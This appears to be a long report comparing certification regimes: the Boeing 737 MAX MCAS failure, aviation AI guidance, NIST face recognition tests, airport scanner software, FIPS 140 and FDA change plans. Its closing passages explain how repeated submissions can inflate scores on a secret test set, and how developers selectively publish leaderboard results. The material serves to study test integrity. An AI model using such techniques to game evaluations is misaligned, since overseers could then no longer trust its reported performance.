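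The assessment also rested on a doubtful assumption about pilots. According to a 2019 report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would promptly correct the aircraft's trim. It tested their reactions in a simulator but didn't simulate a faulty sensor, which would also set off several other warnings. In the two crashes that followed, the crews did not react as Boeing had assumed.

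More testing of the code would probably not have caught the problem, because MCAS worked as its requirements specified. The mistake was in the requirements and in the hazard rating, and the hazard rating also determines how closely anyone checks the rest.

During certification, Boeing got the FAA to agree to remove MCAS from the draft pilots' manual. As a result, the FAA board that decides what training pilots need was not fully aware of what the system did.

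### Boeing's staff as the FAA's representatives

TSA's laboratory sends a manufacturer's staff away before the formal test. The FAA can't do that with an airliner, because it doesn't have enough people who know the aircraft well. Instead it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve documents and make findings on its behalf. Boeing pays its engineers who do this work, but in this role they represent the FAA. Most aviation authorities have similar arrangements.

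For the MAX, the FAA delegated a high percentage of the approvals and findings to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not object to delegation itself, as long as the FAA supervised the work properly. But the FAA office in charge had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited experience of key parts of the project. The office knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

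The team also heard of "undue pressures" on Boeing's delegated engineers. A September 2020 report by the House transportation committee cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegated staff who responded perceived potential undue pressure. In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

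The FAA can choose which findings to make itself rather than delegate, but it can only choose sensibly if it knows which parts of the design are dangerous. MCAS became dangerous partway through the project, and the FAA's main source of information about it was Boeing, whose schedule depended on approval. The panel's plan for scanners had the same weakness, since it let manufacturers assess their own changes.

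### The grounding and the repairs

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that told pilots what to do if the stabiliser moved by itself, but it let the aircraft keep flying. According to the House committee, an FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet would have about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime.

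An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after China and the European Union had done so. The change to the flight manual was meant to let airlines keep flying until Boeing had fixed the software. But like the EU's bottle limit, it relied on people to make up for a fault in the machine, and the pilots had only seconds to react.

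The FAA's review of Boeing's repairs listed MCAS's use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and its ability to reset and push the nose down repeatedly as the second (FAA, 2021). The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Boeing's new software compares both sensors and won't activate MCAS if they disagree. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. Airlines also had to reroute some wiring, test the sensors and make a flight without passengers in each aircraft. Their pilots had to train in a simulator. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) carried out its own review and approved the aircraft in January 2021, with some extra conditions.

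In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tightened the rules for it. The FAA must now approve each company engineer who acts for it and provide advisers for those engineers. Companies face penalties for interfering with the engineers' work. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that controls a safety-critical function without a pilot's command. The FAA also can't delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will behave.

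These changes address what went wrong with MCAS better than a ban on delegation would have. If the FAA had done all the paperwork itself, it would still have needed Boeing to explain the aircraft, and it could have accepted the same assumption about pilots. But the new duties require experienced engineers, which the FAA office had lacked.

### Machine learning in aircraft

MCAS was ordinary software, so an engineer could read its code and see why it acted. A neural network's code doesn't explain its behavior in this way. The first version of the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, describes the implementation as "learned, rather than designed", which means developers can't trace its thousands of weights back to requirements. The FAA expects its general safety rules to be adequate for trained models, but it doesn't expect the same of its existing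 guidance on how to show that software meets those rules.

EASA is further along with detailed rules. It sorts AI by how much authority people give it. At Level 1 the AI helps a person who makes the decisions, at Level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it acts with little or no human involvement. In November 2025 EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. A second proposal will connect them to the existing rules. The following June, EASA (2026) released new draft technical guidance that covers Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

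AI systems covered by the guidance may still be years from approval. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the head of training at a flight school, who says EASA expects no approvals above Level 1 before 2035. EASA also told the magazine that it would at first limit how critical an AI system's job could be.

A draft industry standard for machine learning sets a similar limit. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, the standard's first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. Developers can't apply it to anything above level C, the level for "major" failures. This excludes any function whose failure could directly cause a crash, provided the function is rated correctly. Boeing got this wrong with MCAS, rating the system's unintended activation in normal flight as "major".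 The first edition also leaves out human factors, which were central to the MCAS case, though a separate group is working on them.

The limit makes sense given what testing can show. US guidance allows a "major" failure up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. Flying 300,000 hours without one would support a claim that a system meets that standard, and a hundred aircraft could fly that many in a year. Testing can't support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, and for a neural network, regulators don't have the traceable design they would normally rely on instead.

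In place of that traceability, EASA wants evidence about the data and the conditions in which the system will work. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators that developers should declare those conditions, show that the training data represent them, and test the model on unusual cases as well as normal ones. Developers must also keep the training and test data independent of each other, and monitor the system in service. The FAA suggests stress-testing the AI component extensively, then testing the system and the whole aircraft. Both regulators are thus moving some way towards the closed-box testing that airport scanners undergo.

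The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work and that people must make all the decisions. Their position is understandable after MCAS, although being able to read the code didn't prevent the 737 MAX crashes.

Large language models face tighter limits. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's June draft, reports that artificial general intelligence "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". Developers could use off-the-shelf language models, but only with strict limits on how critical the task is and careful evaluation of the models' performance. EASA would approve a particular use of the model in aviation, which is much narrower than approving it for any use a customer chooses.

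Neither regulator is ready to let a model keep learning in service. EASA told Halldale that it does not permit this in certified environments, though developers can retrain a model offline and release the new version through a documented change process. The FAA likewise requires safety assurance for each new version of a trained model, and accepts that this limits how often developers can update it. It treats models that learn in flight as a research subject because nobody could check every version, and says these models might need new rules such as repeated certification.

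Even the rules for fixed models are unfinished. The draft standard drew about 1,800 comments in its first ballot, and its target date has moved from June 2026 to the end of December, according to EUROCAE, one of the two bodies writing it. The FAA works out its requirements project by project. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on three years of research, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems "confidently".

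## Hidden test data for face recognition and image detection software

Aviation regulators are still working out how to certify a neural network. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software, most of it built on machine learning, without trying to understand how it works. NIST runs the software on photographs that the developers have never seen and publishes how often the software is wrong.

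### How NIST tests face recognition

NIST runs two main tests. In verification (1:1), the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as a passport gate does. In identification (1:N), it searches a gallery of many people for a match to a new photograph, as police do with mugshots.

The developer sends NIST a compiled program, which NIST can run without seeing the source code. NIST (2020) calls these programs "black-box libraries", and its reports don't describe how the programs work. Staff first run the program on a few sample images to check that it gives the same outputs as it did on the developer's computers. Then they time it, run the full evaluation and publish the results under the developer's name.

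Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, set out the rules that protect the test. The software must not contact a server, since it could send the test images to its developer. If NIST catches a program trying, it stops all of that organisation's tests, deletes its reports and may make the violation public. The software also must not learn from the test images, because customers nearly always use such software as delivered.

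NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), as updated in April 2025, limits each developer to submitting one algorithm every four months. This saves computing time and slows down developers who would otherwise "tune to the test data". Each participant must also sign an agreement, write from an organisation's email address and have a real web presence, which makes it harder to invent a second company to get extra attempts.

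Face recognition is much easier to test at scale than explosives detection. Testers can pair each person with every other, so 2,500 people provide more than three million pairs. If none produces an error, that is enough to show an error rate below one in a million. The pairs reuse the same faces, so they are weaker evidence than three million unrelated trials, but NIST has images of far more than 2,500 people. Its 2019 *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Demographic Effects Report* covered nearly 200 algorithms and used more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people.

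By March 2026, the verification test had results for more than 350 algorithms. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that one newcomer's best placing was 112th, on border photographs. At a threshold that accepts one in a million pairs of photos of different people, its software wrongly rejected 1.08% of pairs showing the same person.

The top of the identification table changes quickly. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm had ranked first in most of the scenarios tested. The next month, TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose into the leading group, according to *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026). An unknown company can reach this group because NIST tests every developer's software on the same images.

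Newcomers to the identification test must first do well at verification. NIST (2019) already required "high accuracy", and in October 2026 NIST set a new minimum (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*).

Apart from that entry requirement, NIST doesn't pass or fail anyone, and its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) says that naming a product doesn't imply endorsement. Buyers decide what result is good enough. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* says that many contracts require or assume a NIST evaluation. But the algorithms NIST tests are mostly prototypes from companies' research laboratories, so a buyer still has to check that the product on sale contains the tested version.

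A retrained algorithm counts as a new submission and gets its own results. When NIST adds a new set of images, it normally runs only each developer's two latest algorithms on them. A customer who hasn't upgraded may therefore be using a version that NIST has never tested on recent photographs.

### The 2017 body-scanner contest

In 2017 DHS and TSA used hidden images to look for better body-scanner software. Their Passenger Screening Algorithm Challenge ran on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and offered $1.5 million in prizes. Entrants had to write software to find objects under people's clothes and identify which of 17 body zones they were in. *Detecting Zones and Threat on 3D Body for Security in Airports* (Guimaraes and Tofighi, 2018) used the contest's data, which showed volunteers of different builds wearing anything from summer clothes to heavy winter clothes.

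Intelligence Community News' *DHS S&T announces winners in $1.5M passenger screening algorithm challenge* reports that entrants had six months to train their software on 1,000 images of volunteers. The organisers then tested the software on a larger set that the entrants had not seen, and only the results of this test counted towards the prizes.

Fortune and Lewis's *Prize Competitions for R&D* counts 11,510 entrants, with 508 submissions in the first round and 149 in the second. A leaderboard showed entrants their scores in real time, so they could drop bad ideas quickly. It also gave them an incentive to fit their software to the images used for those scores, but this wouldn't have helped them on the final set.

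DHS announced eight winners in July 2018. Jeremy Walthers won the first prize of $500,000 with a group of deep-learning models that examined the body from several angles. The second prize was $300,000, the third was $200,000, and five more teams got $100,000 each. The software exceeded the organisers' "optimistic expectations", but telling where one body zone ended and the next began was as hard as finding the objects.

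TSA planned to deploy some of the winning algorithms, according to its *Open Threat Assessment Platform (OTAP) Data Collection Efforts* (2018). Several laboratories evaluated them. Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, then packaged them to run on different operating systems and connected them to a prototype of a new, higher-resolution body scanner, according to its *Open Threat Assessment Platform* (2019).

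Development of the scanner has been slow since then. Liberty Defense licensed the design in March 2021, under an agreement that requires its systems to work with government-owned detection algorithms, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Collaboration and crowdsourcing propel HD-AIT airport screening technology to commercialization* (2021). In December 2025, TSA was still paying for design improvements to a kit that would upgrade existing scanners, Liberty Defense (2025) announced. The company says it has also sent the kit to the Transportation Security Laboratory for testing. There is no public evidence that any of the winning algorithms screens passengers. Entrants wrote them in about six months, so writing the software did not cause the delay.

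### Detection software on another company's scanner

Airports have usually bought a scanner and its detection software from the same manufacturer. TSA and Sandia wanted to separate the two so companies that don't build scanners could compete to write the software. They developed common image formats and a software library that passes images from the scanner to the detection program.

By early 2018 a company called Stratovan had written a program that ran on CT scanners from both Rapiscan and Smiths. TSA reported "comparable detection performance" on one type of X-ray data. *Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening* (2019) describes another TSA collaboration, which connected a deep-learning detector to a prototype Rapiscan X-ray machine for live testing. Analogic designed its ConneCT scanner to accept other companies' algorithms, according to a paper published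 by ALERT, a research centre at Northeastern University.

Sandia National Laboratories found that developers lacked data rather than machine learning skill. By 2019 the project had made 1,500 threat scans on two manufacturers' machines and collected 33,000 scans of ordinary bags, 12,000 of which staff had labelled. TSA intended to share threat scans with vetted developers while disguising the size and type of each threat, to avoid releasing classified information. Developers would train on these scans, so a certification test would need different ones.

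SeeTrue (2026), a software company, announced in July 2026 that TSA had certified its program for finding prohibited items for use on the ConneCT scanner. SeeTrue called it the first AI product certified for that scanner and said several US airports had installed it in lanes for pre-vetted passengers. The announcement doesn't give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Still, it shows that TSA will certify one company's software for use on another company's machine, which it refused to do for the parts of a trace detector in 2002.

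In Europe, ECAC also has a category for such software, "automated prohibited items detection systems", and updated its list of evaluated configurations in April 2026. These programs look for banned objects such as weapons, whereas the C1 to C3 standards for cabin-bag scanners concern explosives. SeeTrue says its program has passed ECAC's evaluation on both the ConneCT and Rapiscan's 920CT, but these appear to be much the same scanner, so the second result may add little evidence that the program works on other machines.

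Since ECAC's results apply only to the tested configuration, a retrained version should need a new evaluation, even if the scanner and the product name stay the same. Changes to the scanner can also affect a program from an outside company. If Analogic changed how the ConneCT builds its images, SeeTrue's program might detect less even if SeeTrue changed nothing. An approval for such a program therefore needs to name the exact versions of both the program and the scanner's own software.

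### Why a secret test set wears out

A test set can lose its value even if nobody outside the laboratory sees it, because each reported score reveals a little about the answers.

Suppose a secret test has 10,000 images, half of which contain a weapon, and a vendor submits a program that guesses at random. It will score about 50%, give or take half a percentage point. If it scores 50.4%, its guesses happen to fit these images slightly better than chance. The vendor submits 400 such programs and reverses the answers of any that scored below 50%, so the programs now average about 50.4%. The vendor then combines all 400 into a final program that takes their majority vote, which scores about 56% on the secret test but would still score about 50% on new images.

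The vendor doesn't need to see the images to do this. Each program can compute its guess from the pixels with any arbitrary rule that always gives the same answer for the same image. So NIST would not prevent the attack by running the software itself.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed in *The Ladder* (2015) that *k* submissions scored on *n* items can raise a score by about √(*k*/*n*) without any real skill. With 400 submissions and 10,000 items, that is 0.2, or 20 percentage points. The formula leaves out a constant, which is about a third for the majority vote, so the vendor gains 6 points. Luck normally moves a single score by only half a point, so anyone who didn't know about the other 400 submissions would take a 6-point gain as strong evidence of skill.

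Most of the gain comes from combining the programs. Simply picking the luckiest of the 400 would raise the score by about 1.5 points.

Honest developers can also make a test less reliable by using it repeatedly, though more slowly. A developer who keeps every change that raises the score and drops every change that lowers it will sometimes keep one that raised it only by chance.

### Making a test set last longer

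The tester can allow fewer submissions or use more items. For the majority-vote attack, the unearned gain in percentage points is roughly:

| Submissions | 1,000 items | 10,000 items | 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 400 | 19 | 6 | 2 |

Limiting submissions is the easiest remedy for the tester. At NIST's rate of three a year, a developer would need about 133 years to make 400 submissions. The burden falls on developers who update often and on their customers. If a company released a new version every month, three of every four would go untested.

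Rounding scores to whole percentage points would barely slow the attack, because about a third of the random programs would still get a score other than 50%, and those are the most useful to the vendor. Reporting only whether a program reached 95% would work much better, since every random program would fail. But a vendor whose program is already close to 95% could still learn something from a series of passes and failures. Less feedback also makes it harder for an honest company to find out what went wrong, and US procurement rules give a supplier the right to know the specific reasons it failed.

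Blum and Hardt proposed reporting a new score only when it beats the developer's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise, the developer sees the old score again. With a margin of two points, nearly all of the 400 random programs would get the same score, so the developer would learn almost nothing from submitting them. Blum and Hardt proved that under this rule the error in the best reported score grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of submissions.

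Their rule suits a competition better than a certification scheme. In a competition only the best entry matters, but a buyer of safety equipment also needs to know when an update has made the product worse, and this rule would hide that. A certifier could keep the true scores private and announce only that a version had fallen below the standard. Each announcement would leak a little information about the hidden test data, though far less than a full score would.

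New items fully restore the test if they are unrelated to the old ones, but someone has to make them. New photographs of faces are fairly cheap, while scanning real explosives requires a laboratory that can handle them safely. A new set may also be easier or harder than the old one, so the tester has to run some earlier software on it before comparing scores.

In July 2026, NIST launched a voluntary programme to test general AI models on hidden data supplied by outside organisations. Organisations that contribute a dataset nobody else can access learn how leading models perform on it, and developers learn how their models compare with others (NIST, 2026). The first three tasks test how well models analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's announcement. The programme is still small and started with results from only one model.

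### Checking a test that nobody can see

The main objection to secret tests is that outsiders can't check them. The tester may have labelled some images wrongly or chosen images unlike those the software will process in use.

Wrong labels matter more as software improves. The newcomer that came 112th in NIST's test missed about 1% of the pairs labelled as showing the same person. If 0.5% of those pairs actually showed different people, nearly half of the misses would be NIST's mistakes. With a public test set, a developer could look at the pairs its software got wrong and report the wrong labels.

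A tester can publish almost everything except the test items. NIST publishes its rules, its software interface and each algorithm's error rates, including rates for different groups of people. Its preliminary check also shows developers that NIST is running their software correctly. None of this would reveal whether a test item was labeled incorrectly.

A second laboratory with its own secret test items could help reveal mistakes. If the two laboratories got very different results for the same software, they would know to look for an error. HECTOS's *Final Report Summary*, from an EU research project on certifying security products, accepts that schemes may have to restrict access to test methods and results to avoid helping attackers, and calls for procedures that keep tests consistent between laboratories. Using a second laboratory roughly doubles the cost, and it would not reveal the error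 if both used the same flawed method, which may have happened with Europe's cabin-bag scanners.

The tester could also release old items once it has replaced them. If it published a digital fingerprint of the whole set before the test, it could later prove that it hadn't swapped any items. But it can't publish millions of people's mugshots and border photographs, and old scans of explosives might still help a bomber. For such data, the best substitute is probably to let an independent auditor inspect a random sample of the items and their labels.

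Anyone can check a public test set, but developers can also train on it, and then a high score proves very little. For safety approval, a secret set that a few independent people can inspect seems better.

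## Cryptographic modules and medical AI: approving products that change often

NIST scores each version of a face recognition program separately and leaves buyers to decide how to treat untested versions. Regulators of encryption products and medical AI need a rule for untested versions of those products. An encryption product may need a security fix within days, and a company that sells AI to hospitals may want to retrain it every few months.

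### How FIPS 140 works

A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data, signs it or generates the keys. It can be a chip, a circuit board or a software library. US federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive data must use modules that meet Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly approve modules that meet the standard, which they call validation. They have validated more than 5,000 since the programme began, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016).

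NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) states that if an agency encrypts data with an unvalidated module, the government treats the data as "unprotected plaintext", as though nobody had encrypted it.

The vendor hires an accredited private laboratory to test the module against a published standard, which has four security levels and covers 11 areas. The manual's suggested tools for testing hardware include dentist's picks, a heat gun and a hammer. Government reviewers then check the laboratory's report and issue a certificate, which normally lasts five years.

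TSA has to hide its test items, but NIST can publish nearly everything about its tests. An encryption algorithm has a correct output for each input, so a tester can generate new inputs and check the product's outputs against the correct ones. A vendor that tunes its product to pass ends up implementing the algorithm correctly. NIST already runs a server that automates these tests, and a vendor can use it for every release. The tests are less useful for finding mistakes elsewhere in the code, such as one that leaves a key in memory where another program can read it.

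### Which changes need a retest

The manual defines twelve kinds of submission. These six show the range:

| Submission | What has changed | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor update | Contact details or wording | Submits the correction |
| Non-security relevant | Code that doesn't affect security | Confirms this and tests the new version |
| Operational environment update | The system on which the module runs | Retests the algorithms and runs the full regression tests |
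| Vulnerability repair | Only what the repair requires | Tests the affected requirements and runs set regression tests |
| Update | Less than 30% of the security features | Tests the affected requirements and runs regression tests |
| Full submission | Anything more, or a new module | Tests the whole module |

Regression tests check that functions that used to work still do.

The 1998 plan for airport scanners let manufacturers classify most of their own changes. Under FIPS 140, a laboratory has to confirm the category of each change, and the government can overrule the laboratory. A laboratory that didn't test the original module must get the source code of both versions and check that there are no other modifications, "including unintentional" ones. The vendor pays the laboratory, which could make it lenient, but someone outside the company has still looked at the code.

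The 30% limit applies separately to algorithms, keys and other sensitive parameters, security services, self-tests and security states. Changing two of a module's ten services counts as 20%. This is easy to calculate, but it treats every service as equally important, when one of the two might be the service that releases keys. A vendor could also replace all ten services in five updates without making a full submission, although each update would still have to pass the regression tests and meet current guidance, which reduces the risk.

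### How long the queue is

Government reviewers fell far behind after the programme adopted FIPS 140-3, the current version of the standard. By February 2024 only 19 modules had completed validation under it, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. The programme began issuing temporary certificates, which last two years and require a less rigorous review. The testing company atsec said these certificates gave "reduced assurance".

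They didn't shorten the wait much, according to Lawlor (2025), a presentation from the testing company Lightship Security. In September 2025 the government had 236 modules on its list and, by Lightship's estimate, about 15 people to deal with them. It had issued seven validations in August and September. At that rate it would have needed more than five years to clear the list. It aimed to have no queue by mid-2026.

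NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) shows progress. On 24 November 2026 the list had 182 modules, 174 of them named. Only 12 of the named modules were waiting for a review to start, and eight of those had been waiting less than a month. The other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had been waiting since 2025.

Most of the delay now comes after that stage. Reviewers were examining 72 modules. Another 65 were back with the laboratories, which had to answer comments or correct their submissions, so hiring more reviewers would do little to speed those up.

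Recent cases give an idea of the total time. One Intel module spent at least 341 days on the list before May 2026, including 250 waiting for a review to start (sec-certs, *FIPS 140 MIP entry*). SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May 2026 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*), and it was still in the comment stage six months later.

These times leave out the laboratory's own tests. In June 2026 laboratories were testing another 233 modules, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026). For version 3.5 of OpenSSL, an encryption library that many other products use, the whole process took about 19 months, from release in April 2025 to certification in November 2026, according to Hurst's *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (2026). Companies that build OpenSSL into their products then had to prepare and test their own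 releases.

NIST hopes to save time by automating more of the process. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, by Celi, Calis and colleagues, describes a project with Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and several laboratories to put test evidence into a standard format and submit it through a common system. This should reduce the number of incomplete reports sent back and forth. But a person will probably still have to judge whether a change affects security, which is the hard part. NIST also paused applications from new laboratories in March 2026 (*NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-163-2026*), so for now any extra testing capacity has to come from existing laboratories.

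### The approved version or the repaired one

If someone discovers a flaw in a validated module and the vendor repairs it the same day, the certificate still covers only the old version. Until the repaired version passes laboratory testing and government review, an agency can use either the approved version, which attackers may know how to break, or the repaired one, which officially counts as providing no protection.

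The vulnerability category shortens this period by letting the vendor ignore most guidance issued since the original validation, provided it changes only what the repair requires. The government normally removes the old version from the certificate only after it approves the repair, so the old version can stay approved for months after the flaw becomes public.

In January 2025 FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, acknowledged that providers sometimes can't both use validated software and avoid known vulnerabilities (FedRAMP, 2025). It generally preferred the "update stream", meaning the latest patched version of a validated module. Many patches leave the tested cryptography alone, but FedRAMP generally preferred the patched version even when a patch changed it. Providers also had to show that new major versions went to the government for validation within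 six months of release, which limits how far the software can move away from anything a laboratory has tested.

This seems right for encryption. A known flaw is a definite problem, while an unvalidated patch to a validated module is probably fine.

Vendors have changed their advice as a result. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, has offered both the exact certified modules and patched versions. Ubuntu's *Overview of FIPS-certified modules* warns that the certified ones get no security updates and are "likely to contain vulnerabilities". Canonical's *How to manage FIPS* now recommends against them, and Canonical won't offer them for releases from 22.04 onwards. Bouncy Castle (2025), which makes encryption libraries, also began offering patches under the FedRAMP policy, but it interprets the policy more narrowly, as allowing only patches that leave the cryptographic functions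 unchanged.

FedRAMP kept the exception in the new rules it launched in June 2026. In October it added a note to its *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) that the exception doesn't cover new algorithms, since no laboratory has tested them in that module.

The note matters because agencies are supposed to be moving to post-quantum algorithms, which should withstand attacks by future quantum computers. By December 2026, only 23 of the 854 FIPS 140-3 records that Hurst collected covered either of two such algorithms. Web browsers were already using post-quantum methods to agree on keys, so people with up-to-date browsers may have protection that agencies are still waiting to buy.

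### When certificates expire together

On 21 September 2026 the programme moved its FIPS 140-2 certificates to a "historical" list (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). The modules met an older standard but were no less secure than the day before. Under a rule that NIST (2022) announced years earlier, agencies may keep using them in existing systems but not in new ones. Europe's rule for expired airport equipment is stricter because it also bars the use of equipment already installed.

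A common expiry date pushes vendors towards the newer standard without making customers replace everything at once. But a certificate can expire before its replacement is ready. This appears to have happened to Ubuntu 22.04's version of strongSwan, which encrypts connections between networks. Its FIPS 140-3 certificate expired on 2 December 2026, probably because it was a temporary two-year certificate. Eight days earlier, a strongSwan module for the same release was still in the comment stage. The expired module was no longer on the active list, although nobody had found it unsafe.

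### How the FDA approves changes in advance

Unlike encryption vendors, who can't predict which flaw someone will find next, a company that makes medical AI often knows what it wants to change, because it plans to retrain its model as it collects more data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets the company get approval for such changes before it makes them.

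Ordinarily a manufacturer needs a new FDA review if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress made an exception for changes that follow a "predetermined change control plan" the FDA has already approved. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), says a plan should describe the planned modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and release them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. Manufacturers can use a plan on any of the three main routes to market, including the one for high-risk devices.

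The guidance has changed little. The FDA issued the first final version in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, 2024). *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that this version covered AI in general, where the draft had covered only machine learning, but otherwise stayed close to the draft. The FDA replaced that version in August 2025. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that FDA guidance creates no legally enforceable duties. A manufacturer can propose a different sort of plan, but the FDA must still approve it.

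Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was an early device with such a plan. The software shows nurses and other non-specialists how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart.

A plan for software like this might let the company retrain it on scans from more patients. The company could promise to test each new version on patients whose scans it hadn't used for training, and to have cardiologists judge the pictures without knowing which version had helped take them. In the impact assessment, it might consider whether pictures could improve on average but get worse for very overweight patients, whose hearts are harder to scan. If a new version met the plan's targets, the company could release it without asking the FDA again. Diagnosing heart disease would be a different use of the software, so adding it would require a new submission.

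Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that the guidance has a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new submission. Normally, the manufacturer applies the flowchart.

### Where a change plan can go wrong

If a plan compares each new version only with the last, the device's accuracy can decline over many updates. Suppose the plan allows each version to be up to one percentage point less accurate than the last, because small differences in a test may be due to chance. After ten updates, the device could be ten points less accurate, even though every update followed the plan. The manufacturer can avoid this by also comparing each version with the one the FDA originally reviewed.

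Like a secret test set, the manufacturer's test cases become less reliable with repeated use. Under a change plan, the manufacturer usually runs the tests itself, so the plan has to limit the number of attempts or require fresh data.

Oversight is probably weakest after release. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, but this works much better for a broken pump than for software that has become slightly less accurate. If a program misses a tumour and the radiologist misses it too, the patient may not find out for a year, and perhaps nobody will connect the mistake with an update. The program may also be less accurate at a hospital whose scanners or patients differ from those in the manufacturer's tests.

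The 2022 law lets the FDA require a manufacturer to notify people if a device doesn't work as intended under its plan. But to notice the problem, the manufacturer would need to check a sample of the device's answers against later biopsies or expert readings at the hospitals that use it, which is slow and expensive. A plan that includes careful tests before each release but no such checks afterwards has the same gap that GAO found in TSA's checks on installed scanners.

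### Which rule could cope with a retrained AI model

The three rules put the check at different times:

| Rule | When someone checks the change | Who decides that the change is small enough | What it handles badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140 revalidation | Before the new version counts as validated | A laboratory, subject to government review | Urgent repairs |
| FedRAMP's update stream | Often after customers have started using it | The provider, within FedRAMP's limits | New algorithms |
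| FDA change plan | The FDA checks the plan in advance, and the manufacturer tests each version before release | The FDA for the planned types of change, and the manufacturer for each version | Changes that nobody planned |

Of the rules that require a test before release, the FDA's is the fastest, because the manufacturer never has to wait for a reviewer. The FDA therefore has to trust the manufacturer to run the tests honestly and to recognise when a change falls outside the plan. FIPS 140 is slower but can handle a change that nobody foresaw, because the laboratory examines it after the vendor makes it.

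A retrained general-purpose AI model would not fit any of the smaller FIPS 140 categories. Retraining can alter billions of numbers in the model, and a laboratory couldn't compare the two versions and confirm that only the intended changes had been made. It is also unclear how to measure 30% of a model's security features. The developer would have to make a full submission after each retraining. If validation took as long as it did for OpenSSL 3.5, a developer that released a model every two months would have released nine more by the time the certificate arrived.

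FedRAMP's rule would let customers use the retrained model immediately, but the argument for the rule is weaker for retraining than for security patches. A typical patch changes only a few lines of the tested code, whereas retraining a model to fix one fault may create another elsewhere. If the new version has also gained abilities, it is more like a module with a new algorithm, which FedRAMP excludes. The argument applies better to a narrow repair outside the model, such as a rule that blocks one known way of tricking it.

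The FDA's approach suits retraining best, because it depends on test results and doesn't require anyone to understand each change inside the model. But it needs a defined use. A company could get a plan approved for using a general-purpose model to summarise X-ray reports, then replace the model whenever a newer one passed the agreed tests. That approval wouldn't cover the model's ability to write software or answer questions about chemistry.

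For a plan to cover everything the model does, its developer would have to describe in advance how the next version will differ. Developers can say which dangerous abilities they will test for, but they often don't know what a new model can do until they have trained it.

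## How AI developers and AI models respond to being tested

Under an FDA change plan, the manufacturer tests each new version itself. Developers of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, also run many of their own tests, and they compete for high scores on public ones. Some have raised their scores without improving their products.

### Picking the best of many entries

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of language models. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site uses the votes to give each model a score that, like a chess rating, takes into account the strength of its opponents.

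*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 suppliers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the site. The researchers found that suppliers could enter several unreleased versions of a model under made-up names and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions on the main ranking shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and another 16 on a ranking for models that handle images. Google tested 10.

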